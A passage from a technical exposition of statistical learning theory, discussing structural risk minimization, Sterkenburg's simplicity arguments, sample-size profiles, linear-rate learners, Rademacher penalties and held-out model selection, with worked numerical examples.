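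The sign of $x^{50}-0.5$ has degree 50 but only two terms. With the same weights as before, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$ and constants set to 1, SRM's sample size for this comparator is 24,927 if we group by degree and 3,952 if we group by terms. For a polynomial of degree 5 with all six terms, it is 5,085 by degree and 8,031 by terms. Both groupings give valid guarantees for every polynomial, so the choice between them depends on what we expect a good predictor to look like. Grouping by terms is better if we expect a few high powers to matter, and grouping by degree is better if we expect a smooth curve with few turns.

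### Classes added after the data

The freedom to choose classes and weights seems to make SRM's preference for simplicity empty. After seeing the sample, we could give a very high-degree polynomial that fits it perfectly its own class with weight $\frac12$. SRM would then return it with hardly any penalty. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober raised this "subfamily problem" in 1994 for other model selection methods, and Sterkenburg restates it for SRM.

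The union bound fails when we add a hypothesis built from the sample. The chance that the gap of $h$ exceeds its penalty is guaranteed to be at most $w(h)\delta$ only if we fix $h$ in advance. Suppose the labels of 1,000 distinct instances are coin tosses, and we add the hypothesis that memorizes them and give it weight $\frac12$. At $\delta=0.05$ its penalty is 0.047 and its empirical error is 0, so the bound would limit its true error to 4.7%, but its true error is 50%. If the hypothesis had been fixed in advance, the chance of such a failure would be at most 2.5%, whereas this construction fails on every sample.

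To include the memorizing hypothesis legitimately, we would have to list in advance one hypothesis for each of the $2^{1000}$ labellings those instances could receive. Their average weight would then be at most $2^{-1000}$. The penalty at that weight is 0.59, so the bound holds again but is too loose to be useful.

Sterkenburg concludes that any advice drawn from SRM depends on the classes chosen before sampling, so it cannot include a general preference for lines over parabolas. Someone who thinks of a promising class only after looking at the data can still use it by collecting fresh examples, because the weights only have to be fixed before drawing the sample used in the bound.

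### When the better class is the complex one

A grouping based on a wrong guess about the problem should give worse results. *Simple Models in Complex Worlds* (Bargagli Stoffi, Cevolani and Gnecco, 2022) calculates how much worse for two classes, a simpler one with VC dimension $d_S$ and a more complex one with VC dimension $d_C$, neither containing the other. The paper covers regression with a bounded loss, but the same argument applies to classification. The data come from a member of one of the classes, plus noise. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the lowest true errors in the two classes, and let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_C$ be the gap bounds for the classes, each with failure probability $\delta/2$.

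When both gap bounds hold, the lowest empirical error is within $\varepsilon_S$ of the lowest true error in the simpler class, and within $\varepsilon_C$ in the complex class. ERM therefore picks a hypothesis from the better class if the difference $\Delta$ between the two lowest true errors exceeds $\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_C$. SRM adds the penalties, which favors the simpler class by $\varepsilon_C-\varepsilon_S$. This lowers the threshold for $\Delta$ to $2\varepsilon_S$ if the simpler class is better, and raises it to $2\varepsilon_C$ if the complex class is better.

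Their formula for the gap is $\sqrt{(d\ln\frac{2em}d+\ln\frac8\delta)/m}$ for losses between 0 and 1. With $d_S=5$, $d_C=50$, $\Delta=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, it gives these sample sizes:

| Rule | Better class | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Either | $\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_C<\Delta$ | 18,200 |
| SRM | Simpler | $2\varepsilon_S<\Delta$ | 4,800 |
| SRM | More complex | $2\varepsilon_C<\Delta$ | 42,700 |

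Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues conclude that a preference for simplicity can "provably" slow learning. That is too strong, as Sterkenburg also suggests, because these sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues acknowledge this limit and outline simulations that could test the result, but they report none.

The result also concerns finding the right class, which is a different aim from predicting well. If the complex class is better, the same two gap bounds guarantee that both rules have a true error within $2\varepsilon_C$ of the best. If the simpler class is better, they guarantee a true error within $2\varepsilon_S$ of the best for SRM, but only within $\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_C$ for ERM. When the complex class is better, SRM may need more samples than ERM to choose it, but its guarantee on the true error is no worse.

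### The case for preferring small classes

The philosopher John Norton holds that simplicity is only a stand-in for background facts. On this view, preferring low-degree polynomials works where they happen to be good, so justifying the preference with SRM's guarantees would be circular. Sterkenburg replies with what he calls a means-ends argument.

Its first version, from 2025, concerns ERM. The PAC guarantee requires a class of finite VC dimension, and it is stronger when the dimension is lower. The class should therefore be as small as knowledge of the problem allows. If only the strength of the guarantee mattered, the best choice would be a class with a single hypothesis, which leaves nothing to learn.

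The 2026 version extends the argument to classes of infinite VC dimension. Getting SRM's computable bound and oracle inequality requires accepting a worse fit in exchange for a smaller class. One should want those guarantees, so one should make the trade. The argument does not assume that the best hypothesis lies in a small class.

Sterkenburg argues that the trade is worth making even though the best hypothesis might be complex, because the possible gain is large and the possible loss is small. Peter Grünwald and others call this idea luckiness. In one example, each instance has two features, so it is a point in the plane. The learner can run ERM on all quadratic separators, which label a point by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most 2, or run SRM on two nested classes, half-planes and quadratic separators, with weight $\frac12$ each.

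Sterkenburg's draft gives these classes VC dimensions 4 and 5, but the correct values are 3 and 6. The polynomials $a+bx+cy$ have three coefficients, and adding terms in $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$ makes six. If six points do not all lie on one conic, the curve where a nonzero polynomial of this kind equals 0, then for any values we choose at those points, some quadratic polynomial takes them. The class therefore shatters the six points.

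For seven points $z_1,\dots,z_7$, the vectors $(p(z_1),\dots,p(z_7))$ given by quadratic polynomials $p$ span at most six dimensions. So there are numbers $a_i$, not all zero, with $\sum a_ip(z_i)=0$ for every such $p$, and we can choose their signs so that at least one is negative. We label a point 0 where $a_i<0$ and 1 elsewhere. A polynomial that produced this labelling would make the sum strictly positive, but the sum must be zero. The same argument gives 3 for half-planes. Bargagli Stoffi and colleagues cite the rule that the VC dimension of a linear model equals its number of parameters. The argument agrees with this rule, since a quadratic polynomial is linear when $x^2$, $xy$ and $y^2$ are treated as extra variables.

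With 1,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and constants set to 1, ERM's gap bound for quadratic separators is 0.095. SRM with weight $\frac12$ on each class has a penalty of 0.082 for half-planes and 0.098 for quadratics. SRM's gain when a half-plane is good enough is therefore more than three times its loss when it isn't. This ratio depends on the VC dimensions, which are 3 for half-planes and 6 for quadratics. If they were 4 and 5, the loss would be about twice the gain, because the weight adds $\ln2\approx0.69$ under the square root and the simpler class would subtract only 1.

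The trade-off is much better with a longer list of classes. Sterkenburg considers 100 nested classes with VC dimensions 1 to 100 and equal weights. For each of the first 95, SRM's bound is smaller than the bound for ERM on the largest class. It is 44% smaller for the 25th class and only 2% larger for the 100th.

### How much of Occam's razor is left

Sterkenburg concedes that the first premise is not fully proved, since some method other than SRM might have similar guarantees without trading fit for simplicity. One possibility is cross-validation, which tests candidate rules on parts of the sample held out from training. The earlier bound of $2n$ on the VC dimension of the hypotheses that a learner can match with $n$ examples partly supports the premise, because it implies that every non-uniform learner, including one based on cross-validation, favours some small class at each sample size.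 But the hypotheses in that class needn't be simple, and may be high-degree polynomials or million-bit programs.

Weights can also cancel SRM's preference among finitely many classes. For example, giving half-planes a weight of 0.047 and quadratic separators the rest makes their penalties equal, so SRM becomes ERM on the quadratics. No choice of weights can fully cancel the preference over an infinite list of classes, because the penalties of later classes grow without bound. In the MDL rule, the penalties of hypotheses differ only because of their weights.

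The luckiness argument is weakest when SRM needs a late class. If ERM's bound was too loose to be useful, SRM's slightly looser bound is not useful either. Sterkenburg answers that we can at least see this from the computable bound, and treats a choice from far down the list as a sign that the classes suit the problem badly. This is too pessimistic when the sample is large. In the earlier example with 100 equally likely intervals and 10,000 examples, SRM picks degree 99, and its computable bound on the true error is still only about 11%.

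Some writers doubt that any of this should be called Occam's razor. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that the usual statements of the principle leave "simplicity" undefined and that its relevance to decision making is unclear. Gilbert Harman and Sanjeev Kulkarni, in work on the philosophy of induction, describe SRM as trading fit against "something else", because VC dimension and the number of parameters can disagree, as they do for the sine curves. Sterkenburg replies that VC dimension is a reasonable meaning of simplicity for a class, because it precisely measures how many patterns the class can fit and does not depend on how we describe the hypotheses.

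The second premise, that one should want these guarantees, is harder to defend for modern neural networks, which often predict well even though training selects them from an enormous class without an explicit penalty. Sterkenburg leaves this case to later work.

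## How small the sample sizes can be

All the sample sizes so far are upper bounds for particular learners, and they depend on the user's choice of classes and weights, as with the two groupings of the polynomials. No learner has the smallest possible $m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta,h)$ for every $h$ at once, because for any single $h$, a learner that always outputs $h$ needs no examples to compete with it.

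### Favouring one hypothesis

Given any non-uniform learner $A$, any hypothesis $h_0$ and a fixed $\delta$, we can build a new learner that gives half of its sample to $A$, which returns a hypothesis $g$. The new learner then compares $g$ with $h_0$ on the other $t$ examples. It returns $g$ if $g$'s empirical error there is lower by more than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)/t}$, and $h_0$ otherwise.

If the true risk of $g$ is no lower than that of $h_0$, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that $g$ wins by that margin to $\delta$. If it is lower, either choice is at least as good as $h_0$. So at every sample size the output is at least as good as $h_0$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the required sample size for $h_0$ is zero. The learner competes with any other $h$ at accuracy $\varepsilon$ and failure probability $\delta$ once $A$ competes with $h$ at accuracy $\varepsilon/2$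 and failure probability $\delta/2$ and $t\ge32\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

A function that was smallest for every hypothesis would therefore have to be zero everywhere. Its learner would have to match every hypothesis in the class without any data, which is impossible if any two of them disagree. We can only judge a learner by its profile, the sample sizes of all the hypotheses together.

### Pairs of hypotheses and noisy labels

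Suppose that $h$ and $g$ give different labels to some instance $x$. Let $D$ always draw $x$, and let the label agree with $h$ with probability either $\frac12+\gamma$ or $\frac12-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is just above $\varepsilon/2$. The true errors of $h$ and $g$ then differ by more than $\varepsilon$, so to compete with the better one, the learner must find out which label is more likely. This is the same as telling a coin with bias $\frac12+\gamma$ from one with bias $\frac12-\gamma$.

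For an odd number of tosses, a majority vote has the smallest possible total probability of error over the two coins. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, it needs about 270 tosses, so at least one of the two hypotheses needs about 270 examples. The number rises to about 1,080 at $\varepsilon=0.05$, and in general is of order $\log(1/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$.

The argument applies to every pair of hypotheses in a class, so at most one hypothesis can have a sample size below this level. The favoured $h_0$ can be that one. The test against $h_0$ increases the sample sizes for the other hypotheses, but the increase is of the same order as their sample sizes without the test.

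Learning takes far fewer examples when the labels are noiseless. If one of two hypotheses makes no errors, the learner returns one that fits the sample. Its error exceeds $\varepsilon$ only if the two hypotheses disagree on a region of probability above $\varepsilon$ and every example misses that region. For $\delta=0.05$, 29 examples are enough when $\varepsilon=0.1$, and 59 when $\varepsilon=0.05$.

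Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, point out that a class of only two hypotheses forces an excess error of order $1/\sqrt m$ after $m$ examples, even if the constant may depend on the distribution of the instances. For a class of VC dimension $d$, they note that the classical lower bound uses a single distribution of instances, the uniform distribution on $d$ shattered points. For every learner and every $m\ge d$, some noisy labelling of those points makes the expected excess error at least $c\sqrt{d/m}$, where $c$ is the same for all classes.

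### What constrains the whole profile

We saw earlier that the hypotheses with $m_{\mathcal H}(\frac18,\frac17,h)\le n$ form a group $\mathcal H_n$ of VC dimension at most $2n$. This limits how many hypotheses a learner can favour. Suppose $\mathcal H$ shatters 10,000 points, as polynomials do. By Sauer's lemma, the sharp form of the bound on the growth function, a class of VC dimension 2,000 produces at most about $2^{7219}$ of the $2^{10000}$ labellings of these points. So the hypotheses that a learner can compete with using 1,000 examples produce only a tiny minority of the labellings, although different learners can favour different ones.

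A converse also holds. Take the groups $\mathcal H_1,\mathcal H_2,\dots$ that belong to any non-uniform learner, and run SRM on them with the weights $w(n)=6/(\pi^2n^2)$. For these weights $\ln\frac1{w(n)}\le n$ for every $n$. With $C$ for the constant in the uniform-convergence sample size, the formula of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives, for every $h\in\mathcal H_n$,

$$m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\delta,h)\le\frac{4C\big(2n+\ln\frac1{w(n)}+\ln\frac1\delta\big)}{\varepsilon^2}\le\frac{4C\big(3n+\ln\frac1\delta\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

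If some learner needs $n$ examples to come within $\frac18$ of $h$'s error with probability $\frac67$, then another learner reaches every accuracy and confidence with a number of examples of order $(n+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon^2$. The derivation combines the no-free-lunch argument with SRM's sample size, and it needs the same measurability condition as before. The sample size at one crude accuracy therefore determines the sample size at all accuracies, up to these factors. Choosing a profile amounts to choosing a growing sequence of groups whose VC dimension increases at most in proportion to $n$.

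The factors are large. With $C=1$ and $\varepsilon=\frac18$, the formula gives more than $768n$ examples for an accuracy that the original learner reached with $n$. The new learner also needs to know the groups, which usually means knowing the original learner's sample sizes.

The dependence on $\varepsilon$ is correct, though. Consider the hypotheses with $m_{\mathcal H}(\varepsilon,\varepsilon,h)\le m$, and let $d$ be their VC dimension. After $m$ examples the learner's expected excess error over the best of them is at most $2\varepsilon$, since it exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\varepsilon$. By the lower bound above it is at least $c\sqrt{d/m}$ on some distribution, so for small $\varepsilon$

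$$d\le\frac{4\varepsilon^2m}{c^2}.$$

Halving $\varepsilon$ thus cuts the largest VC dimension this bound allows for a given number of examples to a quarter. In the realizable setting, halving $\varepsilon$ only halves that limit. The theorem of Ehrenfeucht and colleagues gives $d\le32\varepsilon m+1$ for $\varepsilon\le\frac18$ and $\delta\le\frac1{100}$, so with 10,000 examples the VC dimension can be at most 3,201 at 1% error and 321 at 0.1% error.

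### Thresholds at rational points

The weight term $\ln\frac1{w}$ in SRM's sample size sometimes comes only from a bad grouping of the hypotheses, not from there being infinitely many of them.

Consider the thresholds $h_a$, which label the points below $a$ 1, where $a$ is a fraction between 0 and 1. There are countably many, so we can give each its own weight. A natural choice for a fraction $a=p/q$ in lowest terms is $w(h_a)=6/(\pi^2q^3)$. Fewer than $q$ fractions have denominator $q$, so these weights sum to less than 1. With a single hypothesis in each class, SRM's sample size comes from Hoeffding's inequality and is

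$$\frac{2\big(\ln\frac1{w(h_a)}+\ln\frac2\delta\big)}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 1,254 examples for $a=0.5$ and 9,127 for $a=0.314159$, whose denominator is a million. The number of examples grows without limit as the denominator grows, and no choice of weights would avoid this problem for every fraction.

But all thresholds together form a class of VC dimension 1, so one sample size works for all of them. We can compute one explicitly. The true error of $h_a$ is the probability that an instance is below $a$ and has label 0, plus the probability that it is at or above $a$ and has label 1. As $a$ varies, each of these behaves like a distribution function or its complement. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the probability that the largest gap between a distribution function and its empirical version exceeds a given size, using the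 same expression that Hoeffding's inequality gives for the gap at one point. Allowing each part a gap of $\varepsilon/4$ shows that ERM over all thresholds needs at most $8\ln(4/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ examples, which is 3,506 here.

So the single class is better for every fraction with a denominator above about 85, and the separate weights are better below that. We can also combine the two by halving the separate weights and giving the class of all thresholds weight $\frac12$. SRM then uses the smaller penalty for each hypothesis. The threshold at 0.5 needs 1,392 examples, and no threshold needs more than 4,061.

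Giving each threshold a separate weight is wasteful because the union bound adds up their failure probabilities as if they failed on different samples. Thresholds that are close together make nearly the same mistakes, so they mostly fail on the same samples.

In other classes the weight term is necessary. If $\mathcal H$ contains all $2^N$ labellings of $N$ points, some labelling has weight at most $2^{-N}$, so its weight term is at least $N\ln2$. The constraint on profiles also requires at least $N/2$ examples for some labelling, so regrouping the hypotheses can reduce the sample size by at most a constant factor. A term equal to the logarithm of the number of hypotheses is therefore reasonable when they shatter a set whose size is close to that logarithm, but thresholds shatter only much smaller sets.

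### Errors of order 1/m without noise

In the realizable setting, consider the learner that returns a hypothesis fitting the data from the first class that contains one. By the bound of Blumer and colleagues, it needs on the order of $\frac d\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ examples, so its error after $m$ examples is of order $\frac{d\log m}m$. Hanneke and colleagues proved in 2025 that the logarithm is unnecessary. Every non-uniformly learnable class has a learner whose expected error is at most $C_h/m$ for every target $h$, every distribution of the instances and every $m$, where $C_h$ depends only on the target. Lugosi and Zeger had earlier proved a rate of $O(\log m/m)$ for noiseless labels, but only for certain lists of classes.

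A learner that returns an arbitrary hypothesis fitting the sample may not achieve this. For example, the class of hypotheses that assign the label 1 to at most one positive whole number and 0 to the rest has VC dimension 1. Suppose the true label is always 0, and the learner returns the hypothesis that assigns 1 to the smallest number not in the sample. This hypothesis always fits the sample. If the instances are drawn uniformly from the numbers 1 to $N$, its error is $1/N$ until every number has appeared. For large $N$, some number is still missing after $N\ln N$ examples with probability about 63%.

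For $N=1{,}000$, that is 6,908 examples and an expected error of about 0.063%, and their product is about 4.4. For $N=1{,}000{,}000$ the product is about 8.7. The product keeps growing with $N$, so no constant $C_h$ works for this target. A sensible tie-breaking rule would return the constant 0 here. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues report that for every $d$ there are classes of VC dimension $d$ on which some learner that always fits its sample needs order $\frac d\varepsilon\log\frac1\varepsilon$ examples.

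### A learner with a linear rate

To remove the logarithm, we need a better learner for each VC class and a way of choosing among the classes that doesn't bring the logarithm back. Devale and colleagues solve a related problem by training many candidates on one part of the sample and selecting among them on fresh data, with weights chosen in advance. We adapt their approach to derive the learner below, and the proof by Hanneke and colleagues may be different.

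For a single class $\mathcal H_n$ of VC dimension $d_n$, we can use the one-inclusion learner of David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth. Given $s$ labelled examples and a new instance, it lists every labelling that the class produces on these $s+1$ points, and connects two labellings if they differ at exactly one point. It gives each connection a direction without using the labels. If two labellings agree with the sample, they differ only at the new instance, so they are connected, and the learner predicts the new instance's label from the one that the connection points to.

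Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth showed that the connections can be directed so that at most $d_n$ lead away from each labelling. The learner errs only when the connection leads away from the true labelling, so it errs for at most $d_n$ of the $s+1$ possible choices of the new point. Each point is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected error is at most $d_n/(s+1)$.

Let $\mathcal H$ be the union of $\mathcal H_1,\mathcal H_2,\dots$, with weights $w(n)$, and let the target lie in $\mathcal H_k$ for some unknown $k$. The learner splits its $m$ examples in half.

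1. On the first half, it runs the one-inclusion learner for every class, which gives candidates $g_1,g_2,\dots$. (If no hypothesis in a class fits, the candidate is the constant 0.)
2. On the second half, which has $t=m/2$ examples, it counts the mistakes $K_n$ of each candidate and returns the one with the lowest $K_n+\ln\frac1{w(n)}$. As with SRM, only finitely many candidates can win.

To bound the error of the choice, fix the first half, and let $p_n$ be the true error of $g_n$. Each example of the second half is a mistake with probability $p_n$, so

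$$E\big[e^{-K_n}\big]=\big(1-(1-\tfrac1e)p_n\big)^t\le e^{-(1-1/e)\,t\,p_n}.$$

Hence the sum

$$Z=\sum_n w(n)\,e^{(1-1/e)\,t\,p_n-K_n}$$

has expectation at most 1. No single term exceeds the whole sum. Applying this to the term of the selected candidate $\hat n$ and taking logarithms gives

$$\begin{aligned}(1-\tfrac1e)\,t\,p_{\hat n}&\le K_{\hat n}+\ln\tfrac1{w(\hat n)}+\ln Z\\&\le K_k+\ln\tfrac1{w(k)}+\ln Z,\end{aligned}$$

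where the second line holds because $\hat n$ minimizes the sum of mistakes and penalty. The expected value of $K_k$ is $t\,p_k$, and the expected value of $\ln Z$ is at most $\ln E[Z]\le0$ by Jensen's inequality. Dividing by $(1-\frac1e)t$, and then averaging over the first half of the sample, we get

$$E\big[L_D(A(S))\big]\le\frac{3.17\,\big(d_k+\ln\frac1{w(k)}\big)}m.$$

For a cubic target, $d_k=4$ and $\ln\frac1{w(3)}\approx2.7$, so the bound is about $21.2/m$. With 1,000 examples this is 2.1%, while the bound of Blumer and colleagues limits the error of the lowest-degree fit to 19.4%. With a million examples the two bounds are 0.0021% and 0.047%. The ratio between them grows from 9 to 22 because the second bound has a factor that is logarithmic in $m$.

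The comparison flatters the new learner, because its bound concerns the average error and the other holds with high probability. By Markov's inequality, an error of at most $\varepsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ takes $21.2/(\varepsilon\delta)$ examples. For $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ that is about 4,240, more than the 2,248 for the lowest-degree fit. The new bound wins only when $\varepsilon$ is about 0.001 or less. A learner that Hanneke published in 2016 avoids the factor $1/\delta$ for a single VC class, since its sample size is of order $(d+\log\frac1\delta)/\varepsilon$. With it in the first step, the same selection rule gives a sample size of order

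$$\frac{d_k+\ln\frac1{w(k)}+\ln\frac1\delta}\varepsilon.$$

Compared with the lowest-degree fit, this removes the factor $\log\frac1\varepsilon$ and adds a weight term.

No learner can achieve error below order $1/m$ in general. Suppose that two hypotheses agree at one instance and disagree at another, and that $D$ puts probability $1/m$ on the second instance and the rest on the first. With probability about 37%, all $m$ examples miss the second instance. The learner's prediction there is then the same whichever hypothesis is the target, so it is wrong for at least one of them, and the error is $1/m$. (If the prediction is random, the expected error is at least $1/(2m)$ for one of them.) This holds for every $m$, so at least one of the two hypotheses must be such a target for infinitely many $m$.

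The constants $C_h$ are constrained in a similar way to the sample sizes. If the targets with $C_h\le c$ shatter $d$ points, then after $d/2$ examples some labelling gives an expected error of at least $\frac14$, while the guaranteed error is at most $2c/d$. So the VC dimension of these targets is at most $8c$. The derived learner has constants of order $d_k+\ln\frac1{w(k)}$, which is within a constant factor of this limit when the VC dimensions grow at least as fast as the weight terms.

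### Extending the linear rate to noisy labels

The selection step above never uses the fact that the labels are noiseless. It shows that the chosen candidate's expected error is at most 1.59 times that of $g_k$, plus a term of order $1/m$. If the learner multiplies the mistake counts by 0.2 before adding the penalties, the same calculation gives

$$E[p_{\hat n}]\le1.11\,p_k+\frac{5.6\ln\frac1{w(k)}}t.$$

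So selecting among classes adds only order $1/m$ to the error if we allow the learner's error to be a constant factor larger than the comparator's. Similarly, Devale and colleagues cite a known result that ERM on a class of VC dimension $d$ has an error of at most $(1+\lambda)$ times the best error in the class, plus a term of order $\frac{d\log m}{\lambda m}$.

Whether allowing a factor of $1+\lambda$ on the best hypothesis's error gives a better bound depends on how large that error is. If we set the constants to 1 and drop the logarithm, which better learners can avoid, then for $d=6$, $\lambda=0.1$ and 10,000 examples the extra term is 0.6%, compared with $\sqrt{d/m}\approx2.4\%$ for exact competition. If the best hypothesis has an error of 1%, the bounds are 1.7% with the factor and 3.4% for exact competition. If it has an error of 30%, they are 33.6% and 32.4%, so exact competition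 gives the better bound.

Devale and colleagues extend the idea of an "easy target" to noisy labels in another way. In their definition, the constants depend on the probability of each label at each instance rather than on the comparator. The guarantee must then hold against the best hypothesis in the class for every distribution of the instances. They observe that SRM's guarantees do not directly imply this one.

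For signs of polynomials, no learner can satisfy this requirement. The earlier argument about blocks of whole numbers gives, for any learner, a single labelling on which its expected error is above $\frac14$ after $n$ examples from the $n$th block, for every $n$. On each block, the sign of some polynomial matches the labelling, so the best error in the class is always 0. Under the comparator version, the required sample size grows with the degree of the polynomial that fits the $n$th block, and that degree may grow with $n$.

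## Penalties measured on the sample

SRM's penalty for a class depends on its VC dimension, which describes the worst case over all sets of points. The points in a given sample may be much easier. Suppose that 1,000 instances take only ten distinct values, 100 times each. Polynomials of degree 50 have VC dimension 51, and the bound on expected true error that Bartlett, Boucheron and Lugosi give for VC classes assigns them a penalty of 0.71. But ten points have only 1,024 possible labelings, and polynomials of degree 9 can already produce all of them.

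Bartlett and colleagues also show how to replace such a penalty with one computed from the data. Let $\hat h_n$ be the output of ERM on $\mathcal H_n$, and let $R_n$ be an estimate of its true error that is rarely much too low:

$$P\big(L_D(\hat h_n)>R_n+\varepsilon\big)\le c\,e^{-2t\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{for every }n\text{ and }\varepsilon>0.$$

The number $t$ acts as an effective sample size. The learner returns the $\hat h_n$ with the lowest score $R_n+\sqrt{\ln n/t}$. By the union bound, the chance that any candidate's true error exceeds its score by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

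$$\sum_n c\,e^{-2t(\varepsilon+\sqrt{\ln n/t})^2}\le c\,e^{-2t\varepsilon^2}\sum_n\frac1{n^2}<2c\,e^{-2t\varepsilon^2}.$$

So the score is a reliable bound for whichever candidate the learner picks. The empirical error of $\hat h_n$ is at most that of any comparator in $\mathcal H_n$, which on average equals the comparator's true error. Together these facts give an oracle inequality:

$$E[L_D(A(S))]\le\min_n\Big\{\inf_{h\in\mathcal H_n}L_D(h)+E\big[R_n-L_S(\hat h_n)\big]+\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}t}\Big\}+O\Big(\frac1{\sqrt t}\Big).$$

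This is the SRM template with a measured penalty. The term $\ln n$ comes from weights proportional to $1/n^2$.

### Fitting coin tosses

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class fits labels that contain no information. Keep the instances of the sample, replace every label with a coin toss, and find the lowest empirical error that the class can reach. If $e_n$ is the average of this error over the coin tosses, the penalty is

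$$M_n=1-2e_n.$$

A single hypothesis mislabels half of the coin tosses on average, so its penalty is 0. A class that shatters the sample can fit every toss, so its penalty is 1. In the example with ten values, a polynomial can do no better than give each value the majority label among its 100 tosses, which mislabels 46.0% of them. Polynomials of every degree from 9 up can do this, so they all have $M_n\approx0.080$.

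The usual definition looks different. It takes independent signs $\sigma_i$, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability $\frac12$, and sets

$$M_n=E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_n}\frac2m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i\,\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne y_i]\Big].$$

The two definitions agree. If we flip each label with $\sigma_i=+1$, the labels become coin tosses, and the sum equals the number of flipped labels minus the number of mistakes $h$ makes on the new labels.

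To see why $M_n$ bounds the gap between true and empirical error, replace the true error with the empirical error on a second, imaginary sample, as Vapnik and Chervonenkis did. Swapping the $i$th examples of the two samples does not change their distribution, so we can multiply each difference in mistakes by a random sign. Splitting the result into one sum for each sample gives

$$E\Big[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H_n}\big(L_D(h)-L_S(h)\big)\Big]\le E[M_n].$$

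Replacing one example changes the left-hand supremum by at most $1/m$ and $M_n$ by at most $2/m$. By McDiarmid's inequality, $R_n=L_S(\hat h_n)+M_n$ therefore satisfies the condition on error estimates with $c=2$ and $t=m/9$. The total penalty for degree 50 in the example is then $0.080+3\sqrt{\ln50/1000}\approx0.27$, compared with 0.71 before, and most of it now comes from the weight rather than the class.

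In *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, Koltchinskii proposed using this quantity as a penalty and proved oracle inequalities for it. Penalties based on the VC dimension are conservative upper bounds on this quantity that hold for every distribution.

Maximal discrepancy is a cheaper alternative. Split the sample into halves and find the hypothesis in $\mathcal H_n$ whose empirical errors on the two halves differ the most:

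$$\max_{h\in\mathcal H_n}\big(L^{(1)}_S(h)-L^{(2)}_S(h)\big).$$

One run of ERM can compute the largest discrepancy $L^{(1)}_S(h)-L^{(2)}_S(h)$ between the two halves of the sample. If we flip the labels in the first half, the empirical error of $h$ on the altered sample is $\frac12(1-L^{(1)}_S(h)+L^{(2)}_S(h))$, so the hypothesis that fits the altered sample best has the largest discrepancy. Bartlett and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee with $t=m/21$, which raises the factor in front of $\sqrt{\ln n/m}$ from 3 to about 4.6.

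Both penalties require ERM on altered labels, which is intractable for many classes. If a heuristic always searches the same subset of the class, the guarantee still holds for that subset. But a heuristic that fits real labels well and random labels badly makes the penalty too small. For some classes we can derive a bound on the complexity instead of measuring it. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) does this for classes that combine simpler ones, such as decision trees and neural networks.

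Another weakness is that the supremum includes hypotheses that ERM would never return. For the class that contains only the constants 0 and 1, $M_n$ is about $0.8/\sqrt m$, even if every label is 1 and one example is enough to choose correctly. Koltchinskii and Panchenko's *Rademacher processes and bounding the risk of function learning* uses local versions of the complexity to get nearly optimal rates in typical cases. Bartlett and colleagues also have a version without square roots, but it includes a term $13{,}096/m$, which exceeds 1 when $m < 13{,}096$.

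Pour and Ben-David point out that even when a class's complexity is measured on the sample, its weight must still be fixed beforehand. Their compression-based learner avoids this requirement.

### Choosing on held-out data

The most common method for choosing among classes uses no complexity measure. It trains one candidate per class on $m-t$ examples and returns the candidate with the lowest empirical error on the other $t$. Sutherland calls this the practical solution when nobody knows what the optimal predictor looks like.

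Suppose that there are $N$ classes, with candidates $g_1,\dots,g_N$. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all $N$ held-out errors are within $\sqrt{\ln(2N/\delta)/(2t)}$ of the true errors. The chosen candidate $\hat g$ has the lowest held-out error, and using the bound once for $\hat g$ and once for the best candidate gives

$$L_D(\hat g)\le\min_{n\le N}L_D(g_n)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2N/\delta)}t}.$$

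With 1,000 held-out examples and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.109 for 10 classes and 0.146 for 1,000.

With infinitely many classes, this rule can fail completely. Let the instances be uniform between 0 and 1, and let every label be 1 with probability 0.9, whatever the instance. The first class contains only the constant 1, which has true error 10%. Each later class contains a single hypothesis that outputs one binary digit of the instance, with a different digit for each class. These hypotheses all have true error 50%. A given digit matches the labels of 20 held-out examples with probability $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. Because the digits are independent, some digit in the infinite list almost surely matches all 20. The constant makes at least one mistake with probability 88%, and the rule then returns a digit. More held-out examples do not help, because some digit almost surely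 still matches them all, though it tends to come later in the list.

Adding $\sqrt{\ln n/t}$ to the held-out error of the $n$th candidate fixes the rule. The condition on error estimates then holds with $c=1$ and $t$ equal to the number of held-out examples. The first digit that matches all $t$ labels is typically near position $2^t$, so its score is about $\sqrt{\ln2}\approx0.83$, while the constant scores about 0.1. Alternatively, the learner can consider only the first $N$ classes and let $N$ grow with the sample. This amounts to giving each of these classes weight $1/N$ and the others weight 0.

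The guarantee compares $\hat g$ with candidates trained on $m-t$ examples, and training on fewer examples can greatly increase the error. Suppose that the instances are random strings of 95 bits and the label is the parity of an unknown subset of the bits (1 if an odd number of them are 1). Each example gives one linear equation for the subset. With 100 examples, the equations determine the subset with probability about 97%. If ten of the examples are held out, at least 32 subsets fit the other 90, so the learner will almost certainly choose a wrong one, which has a true error of 50%.

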